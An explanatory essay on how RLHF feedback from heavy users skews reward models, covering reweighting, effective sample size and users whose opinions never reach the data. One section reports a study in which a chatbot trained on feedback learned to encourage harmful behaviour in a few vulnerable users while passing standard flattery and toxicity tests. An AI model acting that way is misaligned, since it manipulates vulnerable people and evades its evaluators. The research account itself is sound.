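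Contributors to AI feedback usually judge text that a model wrote, so their style can show only in their prompts and choices. Modern models were also trained on far more varied text than BERT was. But a reward model may still be most reliable on the subjects and phrasing of the people who gave it the most data. A developer who tests it on more comparisons from the same people won't notice that it is less reliable elsewhere.

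The distortion could also be smaller if the reward model can distinguish active people's prompts from everyone else's. Suppose it could do so perfectly in the running example. It would then learn a gap of +0.85 for prompts like the active group's and −0.20 for the rest. Both groups would get the style that most of their members prefer, and the 86% share would do no harm. Real prompts will be much harder to tell apart, and paid workers often judge prompts that someone else wrote. Over-representation is therefore most damaging when active people ask the same questions as everyone else but want different answers.

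### Influence without volume

If a system can recognise a group, the group needs very little data to affect how the system treats it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with simulated users who talked to a chatbot about personal problems, such as a temptation to use drugs. Another language model played the users and rated the replies. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but a few, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded the chatbot for encouraging what they wanted to do. Williams and colleagues repeatedly trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, using a method that needs no separate reward model.

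Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The trained chatbot scored about the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, presumably because the tests rarely contained the cues that triggered the behaviour.

The log-odds formula shows how this can happen. Suppose 2% of people always prefer reply A and 98% always prefer reply B. If nothing in the conversation reveals who is asking, A scores 3.89 lower than B and practically disappears. If the conversation does reveal it, the 2% supply all of the feedback for conversations like theirs, and A always wins there. A reward model counts comparisons, as the argument from Twitter assumes, but it can count them separately for each kind of conversation it can distinguish.

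The simulation may have made vulnerable users easier to identify than real people are, since each conversation began with a description of the user's character. But the effect did not depend on describing them as gullible, and a deployed chatbot that stores past conversations has similar information. Paid workers are less exposed to such targeting because the system usually has no information about who will judge its answers. Giving each user equal weight would not have protected anyone in the experiment, because the 2% never contributed more than their share of the feedback.

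## Reweighting the judgements of active users

A reward model's loss has one term per comparison, so a developer can make people count equally by multiplying each term by a suitable weight. Developers already use weights for other purposes. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) calls reweighting one of the most prominent tools for improving training data, and lists methods that give less weight to duplicated text or more to groups with too little data. Weighting individual contributors is much rarer, though the arithmetic is simple.

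### One vote per person

The weighted loss is

L = −(1/W) × [w₁ ln P₁ + w₂ ln P₂ + … + w_N ln P_N],

where each w is the weight of one comparison and W is the sum of all the weights. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary loss. To count each person once, the developer sets a comparison's weight to one divided by the number of comparisons its contributor gave. Someone who gave 86 comparisons gets a weight of 1/86 on each, someone who gave two gets 1/2 on each, and both people's weights add up to one.

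Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes nothing, so it is convenient to scale them to an average of 1. Each group's weight is then its share of the people divided by its share of the comparisons. In the running example, that is 0.10/0.86, or 0.116, for the active group and 0.90/0.14, or 6.43, for everyone else. The weighted share for A is then

0.86 × 0.116 × 70% + 0.14 × 6.43 × 45% = 47.5%,

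which is what A would get with one vote per person, so B wins. If the target counts uses instead of people, and the active group has half of them, the weights become 0.58 and 3.57 and A gets 57.5%.

Dividing by a person's total number of comparisons can give people unequal influence on a subject when they judge different kinds of question. Suppose a programmer gives 99 comparisons on code and one on poetry, and her neighbour gives only one, on poetry. The programmer's poetry comparison has a weight of 0.01 and her neighbour's has a weight of 1. To give them equal votes on poetry, the developer has to divide by the number of comparisons each person gave on that subject.

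Developers also have to apply the weights before they merge judgements. When several people judge the same pair, developers commonly merge their judgements by majority vote before training, as *Diverging Preferences* (2024) notes. The merged label doesn't record who disagreed with the majority, so weighting it afterwards cannot recover their judgements.

### Standing in for people who are missing

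Giving each contributor an equal vote still leaves out everyone who never contributed. Inverse-probability weighting deals with this by giving each person a weight of one divided by their chance of appearing in the data. In the A/B-test example, daily visitors to the website are sure to appear in a one-day test, but occasional visitors have only a 50% chance, so about 50 of the 100 appear. Giving each of those 50 a weight of 2 makes them count as 100 people, so the two groups count equally again.

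For feedback, the two corrections multiply, so a comparison's weight is 1 / (chance of contributing × number of comparisons given). A company can count the comparisons but has to estimate the chance, perhaps from how often similar users have given feedback before. Errors in this estimate matter most when the chance is small. If someone has a 2% chance of contributing and the company estimates 1%, their comparisons get a total weight of 100 instead of 50.

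To post-stratify, a developer needs to know only the make-up of the population. The developer sorts contributors into cells, such as women under 30 who use the chatbot daily, and multiplies each cell's weight by the cell's share of the population divided by its share of the data. The weights of 0.116 and 6.43 are an example with two cells.

The developer often knows the population totals for each characteristic but not for their combinations. Raking adjusts the weights to match one characteristic at a time and repeats until all of them fit. Suppose 100 contributors consist of 40 young men, 20 young women, 20 older men and 20 older women, while the population is half male and 40% young. Adjusting for sex and then for age makes the weighted group 40% young but only 46.9% male, because the second adjustment partly undoes the first. Another round brings the share of men to 49.9%. Korean election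 pollsters may use either method, according to *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026), which applies both to artificial personas.

### When the weights give the right answer

Reweighting by user requires a dataset that records who gave each comparison. Some datasets do, including MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) uses. It has four judgements on each of 10,461 pairs of answers and identifies its 227 contributors, who gave about 184 judgements each on average. In Arena's public log, a visitor with three network addresses would get three users' weight. Giving every account equal weight also makes fake accounts more valuable. Spreading 100 votes over 100 accounts instead of one doesn't change their total weight if the loss weights comparisons equally, but multiplies it by 100 if the loss weights accounts equally.

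Reweighting also requires that everyone in the target population have some chance of appearing in the data. If a cell has no comparisons, there is nothing to reweight. The developer can merge it with a similar cell, but that assumes the two groups have the same preferences.

Weighting a sample to match the wrong population can increase bias. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants and argues that weighting them to match all adults would add bias by pulling the sample towards the profile of non-users. No census counts AI users, so the survey's alternative weights rested on strong assumptions about age and education. Its main results therefore do not depend on those weights. A company that runs a chatbot is in a better position because it has records of its accounts and how often each one is active.

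The hardest condition to check is that, within each cell, the people who appear in the data resemble those who do not. If the occasional users who judge answers have different tastes from those who never do, a weight of 6.43 amplifies opinions that don't represent occasional users as a whole. The condition fails outright when someone's opinion of an answer determines whether they record it.

Weighting people by demographic cell may not help much. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, studied how people use a 0–100 rating scale in PRISM, the dataset from the 1,500 people whom Kirk and colleagues later revisited. Some rate everything high, and some spread their ratings more widely. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English explained these differences. After correction for the number of tests, only gender had a detectable effect, which explained 1.8% of the variation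 in how high people rated. These differences don't affect the choice between two answers, but they show how much people in the same cell can differ.

Raj's own method fits a separate adjustment for each person and pulls it towards the population average, more strongly for people with little data. It reduced the error in predicting people's ratings by 8.6%, but did not change the reward model's accuracy in choosing between answers. It is also not a substitute for equal votes, because its estimate of the population average gives more weight to people whose adjustment it can measure precisely, which favours those who rated more.

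### What weighting costs

A few heavily weighted judgements make an estimate less precise. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted judgements that would give as precise an estimate:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

If the weights average 1, this is the number of comparisons divided by the average squared weight. In the running example, the average squared weight is

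0.86 × 0.116² + 0.14 × 6.43² = 5.8,

so 100,000 comparisons are worth about 17,000. The reason is that 14,000 of them now carry 90% of the weight.

Reweighting works well when data is plentiful. With 17,000 judgements, the weighted share for A is typically off by about 0.4 percentage points, whereas the unweighted share is off by 19. With fewer than about 34 comparisons on a question, the unweighted share would usually be closer to the truth, because the weighted share would vary so much. If the preference gap were five points instead of 25, that threshold would rise to about 820. Reward models are often trained on few comparisons for any one kind of question, so small gaps may not be worth correcting.

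The figure of 17,000 also assumes that everyone outside the active group gave the same number of comparisons. Suppose that 10,000 people gave the 100,000 comparisons. The 1,000 active people gave 86 each, which leaves an average of 1.6 for each of the others. In practice, perhaps 8,000 of them gave one and 1,000 gave six. With one vote per person,

effective sample size = M² / (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/n_M),

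where M is the number of people and each n is one person's number of comparisons. The result is now about 12,200, because most of the vote belongs to people who judged only once. Keeping a single weight of 6.43 for the whole group would avoid this loss, but someone who gave six comparisons would then have six votes.

Repeated judgements by one person reduce the figure further. If someone always prefers short answers, their 86th comparison of a short answer with a long one adds no information beyond the first. When the correlation between two judgements of the same kind by the same person is 0.5, the weighted data is equivalent to 11,000 independent judgements. When everyone always repeats themselves, it is equivalent to 10,000, one for each person.

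But repetition damages the unweighted data far more, because most of it comes from 1,000 people. When r is 0.5, the 100,000 unweighted comparisons are worth only about 2,700 independent judgements. In this example, weighting makes the estimate more precise once r exceeds about 0.1. The usual warning that weighting reduces precision therefore holds only if each person's judgements are nearly independent of one another, which is least plausible for matters of taste.

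Developers can limit the loss by capping the largest weights or by taking the square root of every weight. Both methods leave some of the bias uncorrected. The table uses the two original weights and treats the comparisons as independent.

| Weights | Active group's share of the total weight | Share for A | 100,000 comparisons are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 66.5% | 100,000 |
| Square roots | 45% | 56.3% | 42,000 |
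| Capped at 2 | 26% | 51.6% | 25,300 |
| Capped at 3 | 19% | 49.8% | 21,300 |
| Full | 10% | 47.5% | 17,200 |

The right style wins narrowly with a cap of 3 but loses with a cap of 2. A developer who picks a cap to make training more stable may therefore unknowingly decide which style wins. Square roots seem a poor compromise here, but they would be nearly right if the target counted uses and the active group had half of them.

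### Whether neural networks respond to weights

The calculations so far assume that training minimises the weighted loss. A large neural network may do that and still be little affected by the weights. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and made one kind of picture count up to 256 times as much as the other. Early in training, the networks predicted the more heavily weighted class more often. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test pictures that a network labelled as dogs had no clear relation to the weights. On a typical picture, 82% of the differently weighted networks gave the same label, similar to the 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting values.

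A pair that only one person has judged shows how this can happen. Its best-fitting score gap is infinite whatever the weight, so the weight affects only how quickly the gap grows. For example, two such pairs might have weights of 6.43 and 0.116, with each gap growing at a rate equal to its weight times one minus the probability the model gives the recorded choice. After one unit of training time, that probability is 85% for the heavier pair and 51% for the lighter one. After a thousand units, it is 99.98% and 99.1%, so the model has learned both judgements almost perfectly despite the 55-fold difference in weight.

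When people disagree about the same pair, however, no scores can satisfy both sides, and the weights determine how far the model's scores lean towards each. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a version of this for linear models, which are much simpler than neural networks. Weights change only the speed of training if a model can fit every example, but they help determine the final solution if it can't.

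Reweighting is likely to have much effect on a reward model only if the conflicting judgements concern the same pair, or pairs so similar that the model cannot memorise them separately. Byrd and Lipton also gave 5% of their training pictures the wrong label, but the weights still had little effect because the network could memorise those pictures. MultiPref has plenty of direct conflict, with four judgements per pair, while InstructGPT's data had much less because most comparisons were judged only once.

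*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) later attributed the weights' lack of effect to the loss function. A whole-number weight is the same as repeating an example. Once a simple model fits every example, its dividing line depends on where the nearest ones lie, so adding copies in the same place doesn't move it. This happens with losses that shrink exponentially as the model becomes more confident, such as the Bradley–Terry loss. With a loss that shrinks more slowly, the weights kept their effect, and test accuracy on images was up to 9% higher than with the usual loss and weights. In one theoretical setting, cubing the usual weights worked best. But a reward model trained with the slower-shrinking loss would no longer match the share of people who prefer each answer, which the weights of 0.116 and 6.43 are meant to restore.

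Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that a broad class of reweighting methods, including ones that keep adjusting the weights during training, produces results close to those of unweighted training when the model is large enough. Adding a small penalty for complexity does not help if the model still fits nearly all its training data.

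These results are less worrying for reward models, because developers usually make only one or a few passes through the comparisons to avoid overfitting. When Byrd and Lipton trained BERT to recognise paraphrases, the effect of the most extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle, compared with the usual three or four. Short training therefore preserves some of the effect, but a developer cannot assume that a weight of 6.43 makes a comparison count exactly 6.43 times as much. A stronger penalty on large parameters also restored part of the effect, but the effective weights then depend on the strength of the penalty, which is unrelated to whom the feedback should represent.

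Discarding data is cruder than weighting it but worked better in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. Removing examples from one class clearly changed the predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not undo the change. In the example with 10,000 people, a developer could keep one randomly chosen comparison from each person. That would leave 10,000 equally weighted comparisons, while weighting gives an effective sample size of 12,200. The larger drawback is losing the other 90,000 comparisons and the variety of questions in them.

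### Weights that a computer learns

The best recent evidence that weights can change a reward model comes from methods that learn the weights. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) used 155,577 votes from Arena and a smaller set of comparisons that they trusted (the target set). Their method trains a reward model, measures its loss on the target set, and calculates how that loss would change if each vote had counted slightly more. It then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss and trains again.

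Reweighting with a target set of 6,796 comparisons on science, mathematics and code reduced the loss on separate test comparisons of the same kind from 0.6631 to 0.5572. This means the typical probability the model gave to the better answer rose from about 52% to 57%. Guessing 50% every time would give a loss of 0.6931, so the model had learned very little about these subjects from the unweighted votes. When the team mixed in votes that Arena had flagged as adversarial or as coming from bots, the method learned to give them less weight, and in almost all cases this undid the damage. Weights learned with a model of 0.5 billion parameters also improved models of up to 7 billion, after a single pass through the data.

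The method weights individual votes rather than people. One version calculates the weights from only the text of the question and the two answers, so it doesn't account for how many votes a person has cast. If active users mostly ask about subjects that are rare in the target set, their votes will lose weight because of those subjects rather than how often the users vote.

The method could still serve equal representation if the target set represented people equally. A company could ask a random sample of its users for one comparison each, then use the method to find weights that make the rest of the data predict those answers. The target set might not have to be large, since Driss and colleagues got their best results by setting aside 250 of their trusted comparisons as the target and training on the others. But asking 250 people would measure the public's preference between two styles only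 to within about three percentage points in a typical sample. A target set of experts' judgements would also give the experts' preferences more influence over everyone's answers.

Weights can also reduce a reward model's bias toward long, heavily formatted answers. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) weighted each comparison by how it affected a 9-billion-parameter model's results on the RM-Bench benchmark. Here too, the weights did not depend on who made the comparison. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on questions where the worse answer had the more elaborate style, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where the better answer had it, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The weights were chosen using the same benchmark that produced these figures, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

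Other methods instead weight comparisons by their reliability. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1. At 1 the comparison counts normally, at one half it has no effect, and below one half it counts in the opposite direction. To identify unreliable comparisons, the method has to assume that most comparisons are reliable and that the errors are the minority that doesn't fit. That assumption is dangerous when a small group supplies most of the data. In the running example, only 33.5% of the comparisons favour B, although most people prefer it. A method that treated those comparisons as errors would ignore most people's preference, or even count those comparisons against B.

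*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes multiplying each person's part of the loss by a score for how consistently they answer, for example when they see the same question twice or in a different order. Unless the developer also divides each person's part by the number of comparisons they gave, someone who gives 86 comparisons still has 86 times the influence of an equally consistent person who gives one.

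### Heavy users with rare tastes

Recommender systems, which choose films or products for people, also learn from uneven data, and their developers have much more experience with reweighting it. A popular film gets more clicks partly because more people like it and partly because the site shows it more often. The usual correction assumes that an item's chance of being seen follows a power law in its number of clicks, and divides each click's weight by that chance.

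Onishi, Hayashi and Kamigaito (2025) argue in *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* that down-weighting popular items can go too far. Under a power law, doubling an item's clicks always cuts its weight by the same factor, whether they rise from 10 to 20 or from 10,000 to 20,000. But once nearly everyone has seen an item, further clicks mostly show that people like it. In their alternative, the weight levels off, so very popular items all get similar weights. On a dataset of film ratings, this method more than tripled the number of different films in people's top 100 recommendations without making the recommendations less accurate.

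Dividing by a person's number of comparisons is also a power law, with an exponent of one. This is the right correction if each person should count once. If each use of the product should count once, it overcorrects, because the number of comparisons partly reflects how much someone uses the product, and heavier users should then have more influence.

*Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (Liu, Weis and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to treat heavy users as a nuisance. The researchers studied records of visits to places, reviews of businesses and reviews of books, and looked for people who were both more active than the median user and fonder of unpopular items. These people made up 23–26% of users and 38–45% of the activity. The researchers trained a recommender on a random fifth of users, added people of one type at a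 time, and tested it on the original fifth. Adding active people with unusual tastes improved it the most on all three datasets. They brought more data per person than less active users, but they also helped more than active people with mainstream tastes. Giving them the most weight reduced the bias towards popular items and, in some cases, improved recommendations overall.

A recommender can use one person's rare taste to help a few similar people without imposing it on the rest, whereas a single reward model gives each answer the same score for everyone. The result therefore supports keeping heavy users' comparisons on subjects that hardly anyone else judges, such as an obscure programming language, but not giving those users more say over how a chatbot talks to the public. If the reward model can distinguish such a subject from others, nobody is outvoted on it, and a weight of 1/86 only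 means the model may learn about it too slowly.

### The closest test of equal votes

No published experiment seems to have trained the same reward model twice on the same unevenly contributed data, once with equal votes per person and once without. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) comes closest, but it used DPO instead of a reward model to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 people in PRISM.

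Sana and colleagues used a lottery, like those that select citizens' assemblies, to draw panels of 145 people that match the US adult population on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. People from over-represented groups have a lower chance of selection. The researchers trained one version of the model on everyone's comparisons, with each person's average loss multiplied by their chance of selection. They trained a second on only the 5,737 comparisons from a single panel, counting each member equally, and a third on all the comparisons without weights.

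They then asked every version 3,000 questions based on principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped write. Another AI system, GPT-5.2, ranked the answers. The weighted version beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time, a small but statistically significant advantage. The panel version beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time.

The difference between those figures is puzzling, because Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted loss is the average of the panel loss over all the panels that the lottery could draw, so both versions have the same target. The single panel may have been a lucky draw, which their margins of error do not cover. The panel also had a tenth of the data but the same number of training steps, so the model went through its comparisons about 20 times instead of twice. The panel version also came first when trained for fewer steps, but that run still made about 12 passes.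 The result doesn't establish that a small representative panel is better than weighting everyone.

The experiment provides even weaker evidence about heavy users. It changed the demographic weights and the equal votes together, so the two-point advantage can't be attributed to either one. PRISM participants had a set task and gave about 41 comparisons each on average, so equal votes probably had far less inequality to correct than they would on Twitter. It is also doubtful that panel members resembled the people they stood in for within each group. Only 56 of the 145 were in the American part of the study, so many of those standing in for Americans of the same age and education lived in Britain or elsewhere.

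A company with a feedback button could run the missing test on data it already has. It would train two reward models on the same comparisons, weighting one so that each person counts equally, and check which better predicts a single choice from each of several thousand randomly selected users whose feedback was left out of training.

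## Opinions that never reach the data

Weights change how much each recorded judgement counts, but they can't supply a judgement that nobody recorded. Some people never give feedback, just as 21% of the Twitter accounts in the Sysomos data had never posted. Others respond only when an answer pleases or annoys them enough. Their chance of recording an opinion then depends on the opinion itself, and statisticians call such data "missing not at random".

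### People who never answer

Even regular users of an AI system often give no feedback. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 Google developers who used the company's internal coding assistant over nine weeks, all of whom had made more than ten requests. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of some 36,000 turns, in about 120 conversations. Each conversation belonged to one developer, so at most about 120 developers rated anything and at least two thirds never did.

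Participation was higher on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to American adults in August 2022. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that 31% of the chatbot's users gave some feedback, which means more than two thirds gave none.

In the running example, suppose that half of the less active 90% never give a comparison, and 45% of the other half prefer answer A. A developer can weight the less active contributors to stand in for the silent people and get 47.5% for A, as before. But this assumes that silent people have the same tastes as those contributors. Without that assumption, the developer knows only that 27% of the population are contributors who prefer A. The total share preferring A could be anywhere from 27%, if no silent person prefers it, to 72%, if they all do. More comparisons from the same contributors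 would not narrow this range. The extremes are implausible, but A would win a majority if just 51% of the silent people preferred it.

Some opinions go unrecorded because the interface has no place for them. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and analysed the product's feedback features. They concluded that the features encourage quick, individual verdicts on how well an answer performed and discourage discussion among users. Someone who thinks a chatbot should not give legal advice at all can only mark down one piece of legal advice at a time. (More than three quarters of the respondents were under 35 and 63% were men, but Cooper and Zafiroglu mainly sought out people who had given feedback, so the survey can't show how such people differ from other users.)

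### When silence depends on the opinion

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and receives 300 thumbs-up and 300 thumbs-down, all of them honest. Each row of this table would produce those totals.

| Answers that satisfied the user | Share of these that got a thumbs-up | Answers that did not | Share of these that got a thumbs-down | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 12% | 7,500 | 4% | 300 | 300 |
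| 5,000 | 6% | 5,000 | 6% | 300 | 300 |
| 7,500 | 4% | 2,500 | 12% | 300 | 300 |
| 9,000 | 3.3% | 1,000 | 30% | 300 | 300 |

True satisfaction could be 25% or 90%. The general relation is

odds of satisfaction = (thumbs-up / thumbs-down) × k,

where k is how many times likelier a dissatisfied user is to respond than a satisfied one. In the four rows, k is one third, 1, 3 and 9. A developer who knew that the third row was true could weight each thumbs-up by 1/0.04 and each thumbs-down by 1/0.12, which would recover the 7,500 and the 2,500. The trouble is that k can't be worked out from the counts.

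The same thing can happen with comparisons. Suppose that, among the less active 90% in the running example, people who prefer A are twice as likely to take part as people who prefer B. A then wins 62% of that group's comparisons, although only 45% of the group prefer it. Giving each contributor one vote and weighting each group by its size fully corrects the over-representation of active people, but A still gets 62.9% overall instead of the true 47.5%, so the wrong option wins.

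BlenderBot 3 provides rare evidence about the answers that users don't rate, which are the majority. Its users gave about as many thumbs-up as thumbs-down, as the table shows. Xu and colleagues then paid crowdworkers to judge samples of the chatbot's messages. The crowdworkers called 90% of the liked messages good, about half of the disliked ones, and 82.5% of those that had received no feedback. If users either liked or disliked each unrated message, and crowdworkers would judge each kind as they judged the rated ones, then users liked about 82% of the unrated messages. That would make k between 4 and 5.

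This estimate is fragile. Users probably marked down the worst messages, so the ones they disliked but didn't rate may have been better. If crowdworkers would have called 70% of those good, instead of half, the estimated share of unrated messages that pleased the user falls to 63%. BlenderBot 3 was also much weaker than today's chatbots.

Complaints do not dominate all feedback data. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) counted 563,612 ratings of Anthropic's Claude, of which 79.8% were thumbs-up. They warned that people choose whether to rate and may mostly rate extreme cases. If dissatisfied users were three times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, the true share of answers that satisfied the user would be 92%. If satisfied users were twice as likely to rate as dissatisfied ones, it would be 66%.

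Some opinions also form too late to reach the data. Sharma and colleagues found above-average thumbs-up rates in conversations where Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs or taking over a personal decision. They also found users who had sent messages Claude drafted and later regretted it. A thumbs-up given right after an answer stays in the data even if the user later changes their mind.

Uneven rating rates can bias an estimate of average satisfaction but still leave a reward model's ranking of answers intact. A model fitted to thumbs ratings scores each answer by the log-odds that a rating of it is positive. This equals the true log-odds of satisfaction minus ln k, where k is how many times as likely dissatisfied users are to leave a rating as satisfied ones. If k is 3 for every answer, all the scores fall by 1.1 and their order stays the same, but if k varies between answers, the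 order can change. Suppose that blunt answers satisfy 80% of users but irritate the rest so much that k is 10, while bland answers satisfy 60% and k is 2. Only 29% of the ratings of blunt answers will be positive, against 43% for bland ones, so the reward model will score bland answers higher even though they satisfy fewer people.

### A simulation with a known answer

To test corrections for this problem, a researcher needs to know what the silent users thought. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) met this need by simulating users' silence. They took 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored each answer from 1 to 10, and counted a score of 7 or more as a satisfied user. An algorithm sorted the questions into 18 topics but found no topic for almost half of them. Dropping those left 10,232 answers, of which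 62.5% counted as satisfactory.

The researchers then hid the scores and generated feedback. In each topic, satisfied users responded at a rate drawn at random between 2% and 12%. Dissatisfied users responded k times as often, with k drawn separately for each topic between 1 and some maximum. Every simulated user who responded answered honestly.

The table gives the error of three estimates of the satisfactory share, in percentage points.

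| Maximum k | Raw average | Inverse-probability weighting by topic | Weighting plus prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

When the maximum is 1, response depends only on the topic, and inverse-probability weighting is almost exact. When dissatisfied users can be up to ten times more likely to respond, the raw average is 26% instead of 62.5%, and weighting raises it only to 38%. Weighting helps because the topics with the highest k also have the most ratings, so giving each topic its proper share removes part of the error. But dissatisfied users are still over-represented within each topic, and weights that depend only on the topic can't correct that.

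More elaborate statistics did not help on their own. Each topic has two counts, the number of ratings and the number of positive ones, but three unknowns: the satisfactory share and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. Morandi and Viswanathan tried four statistical models that made only vague or simplifying assumptions about the response rates, and these missed by 22 to 33 points. One was also badly overconfident, with 95% intervals that were typically about six points wide and never contained the true value in 50 repetitions of the simulation.

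The fifth model used rough initial guesses that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time and that k is about 2.5, then adjusted both based on the counts. Its estimate was 54.8%, with an interval from 37.6% to 72.0%. Over the 50 repetitions, the interval always contained the true value, and the estimate was typically off by about five points. But because the interval includes values both below and above 50%, a company couldn't tell from it whether its chatbot satisfies most people.

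The guesses were also close to the simulator's values. The midpoint of the 2% to 12% range is 7%, and the median simulated k was about 3.2. When the maximum k was 1, the guess of 2.5 was wrong, and the model did worse than the raw average.

Morandi and Viswanathan argue that a company can set such guesses from its own dashboard. But the dashboard shows only the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up, which depends on satisfaction as well as on k. By their arithmetic, a ratio of 2 implies that k is 0.9 if 30% of answers satisfy people and 4.7 if 70% do. They suggest assuming 50% and allowing a wide range for k. That is a sensible way to express uncertainty, but it adds no information about the silent users, whereas a measurement of k from another source would.

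The simulation was easier than reality in other ways. Users rated 16.7% of answers in the main test, whereas Morandi and Viswanathan put the usual rate in products at 0.5% to 5%. GPT-4's scores stood in for people's opinions. Whether one answer got a response didn't depend on whether others did, so the simulation had no heavy users and nobody who always stayed silent. It estimated an average and trained no reward model, so it can't show how much a chatbot would improve if its developer corrected the feedback this way.

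### Asking at random

A random sample supplies the missing information because the company decides whom to ask before anyone has an opinion. Suppose it picks 400 of the 10,000 answers in the table of counts, asks the users who received them, and learns that 300 were satisfied. The satisfied share is then 75%, give or take about four points, and k must be about 3. The company can keep using that value to interpret the thumbs that users volunteer until the buttons or the users change. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend a similar check, in which a company compares its corrected estimate with the average of a small set of answers that people have judged.

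Surveys also miss the opinions of people who don't reply. If 80% of the sample replies and 80% of those are satisfied, the true figure for the sample lies between 64% and 84%, depending on what the rest think. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026) analysed customer-service records in which only 6% of conversations ended with a rating. If 80% of those ratings showed satisfaction, the true figure for all the conversations could be anywhere from 5% to 99%. A company with a fixed budget should therefore usually spend it on getting replies from a few hundred people, through reminders or payment, before it pays for a larger sample.

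Another option is to ask inside the product, at random moments, while people still remember the answer. Existing prompts are often far from random. Cooper and Zafiroglu describe how, in 2023, ChatGPT asked users to compare two answers after they had requested a second one. People often request another answer because the first disappointed them, so this kind of prompt over-represents disappointing answers. If the company instead shows a prompt after any answer with a probability it sets, it can weight the responses by that known probability.

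The probability of being prompted also determines whether the feedback represents uses or people. With one prompt per thousand answers, someone who receives 2,000 answers a month sees about two prompts a month, and someone who receives 20 sees one about every four years. That is right if each use should count equally. To count each person equally, the company could prompt every user at one random moment each quarter, though it would still miss people who didn't open the chatbot that quarter. A survey sent to a random sample of all accounts could reach some of them, including people who left because they disliked the chatbot.

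Many people will close the prompt. A company can learn something about them by showing a more prominent version to a random part of the sample. Suppose that 10% of people answer the ordinary prompt and 60% of those are satisfied, while 40% answer the prominent one and 75% of those are satisfied. If everyone who answers the ordinary prompt would also have answered the prominent one, the extra 30% must be 80% satisfied. The company would then know that the people it gained with the prominent prompt are more satisfied than those who answer the ordinary one, but it still wouldn't know what the remaining 60% think.

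### Labels written by a model

Asking people for feedback costs money and interrupts them, so companies would like a language model to judge how satisfied users were in conversations they didn't rate. Hong and Potteiger, who work for a company that sells such analysis, had GPT-4.1 label satisfaction in 8,880 customer-service conversations at a consumer-goods firm. Where customers had left a rating in the chat, the model's labels correlated with their ratings at 0.65. The labels averaged 3.62 out of 5 for conversations that customers had rated and 2.91 for the rest.

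The silent customers seem to have been less satisfied than those who responded, the opposite of the pattern on BlenderBot 3. So a developer cannot assume that customers who give no rating are satisfied. But Hong and Potteiger could check the labels only on conversations that customers had rated, and they acknowledge that some of the gap may come from the model behaving differently on unrated ones.

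In 83 of the 385 conversations with comparable overall scores, the model's label differed from the customer's rating by at least two points. Its labels were often too high when the assistant had been fluent and polite without finishing the job. One customer asked where to buy a product and kept receiving general guidance. The model labelled the conversation 4, but the customer had rated it 1. The model's labels were often too low when the problem remained unsolved but the customer appreciated how the firm had handled it.

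Other tests against people's own reports gave weaker results. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, used 6,474 chatbot answers that 90 Chinese users had scored while planning trips, meals, gifts and study. The scores of general-purpose model judges correlated only weakly with the users' scores, at 0.13 to 0.21. When a judge also received a summary of how the same person had scored earlier answers, the correlation rose to 0.36. A method that only looked up the person's earlier scores reached 0.33, so much of the gain may come from learning how generously each person rates. Neither method can help with the people whose opinions are missing, because they have never rated anything.

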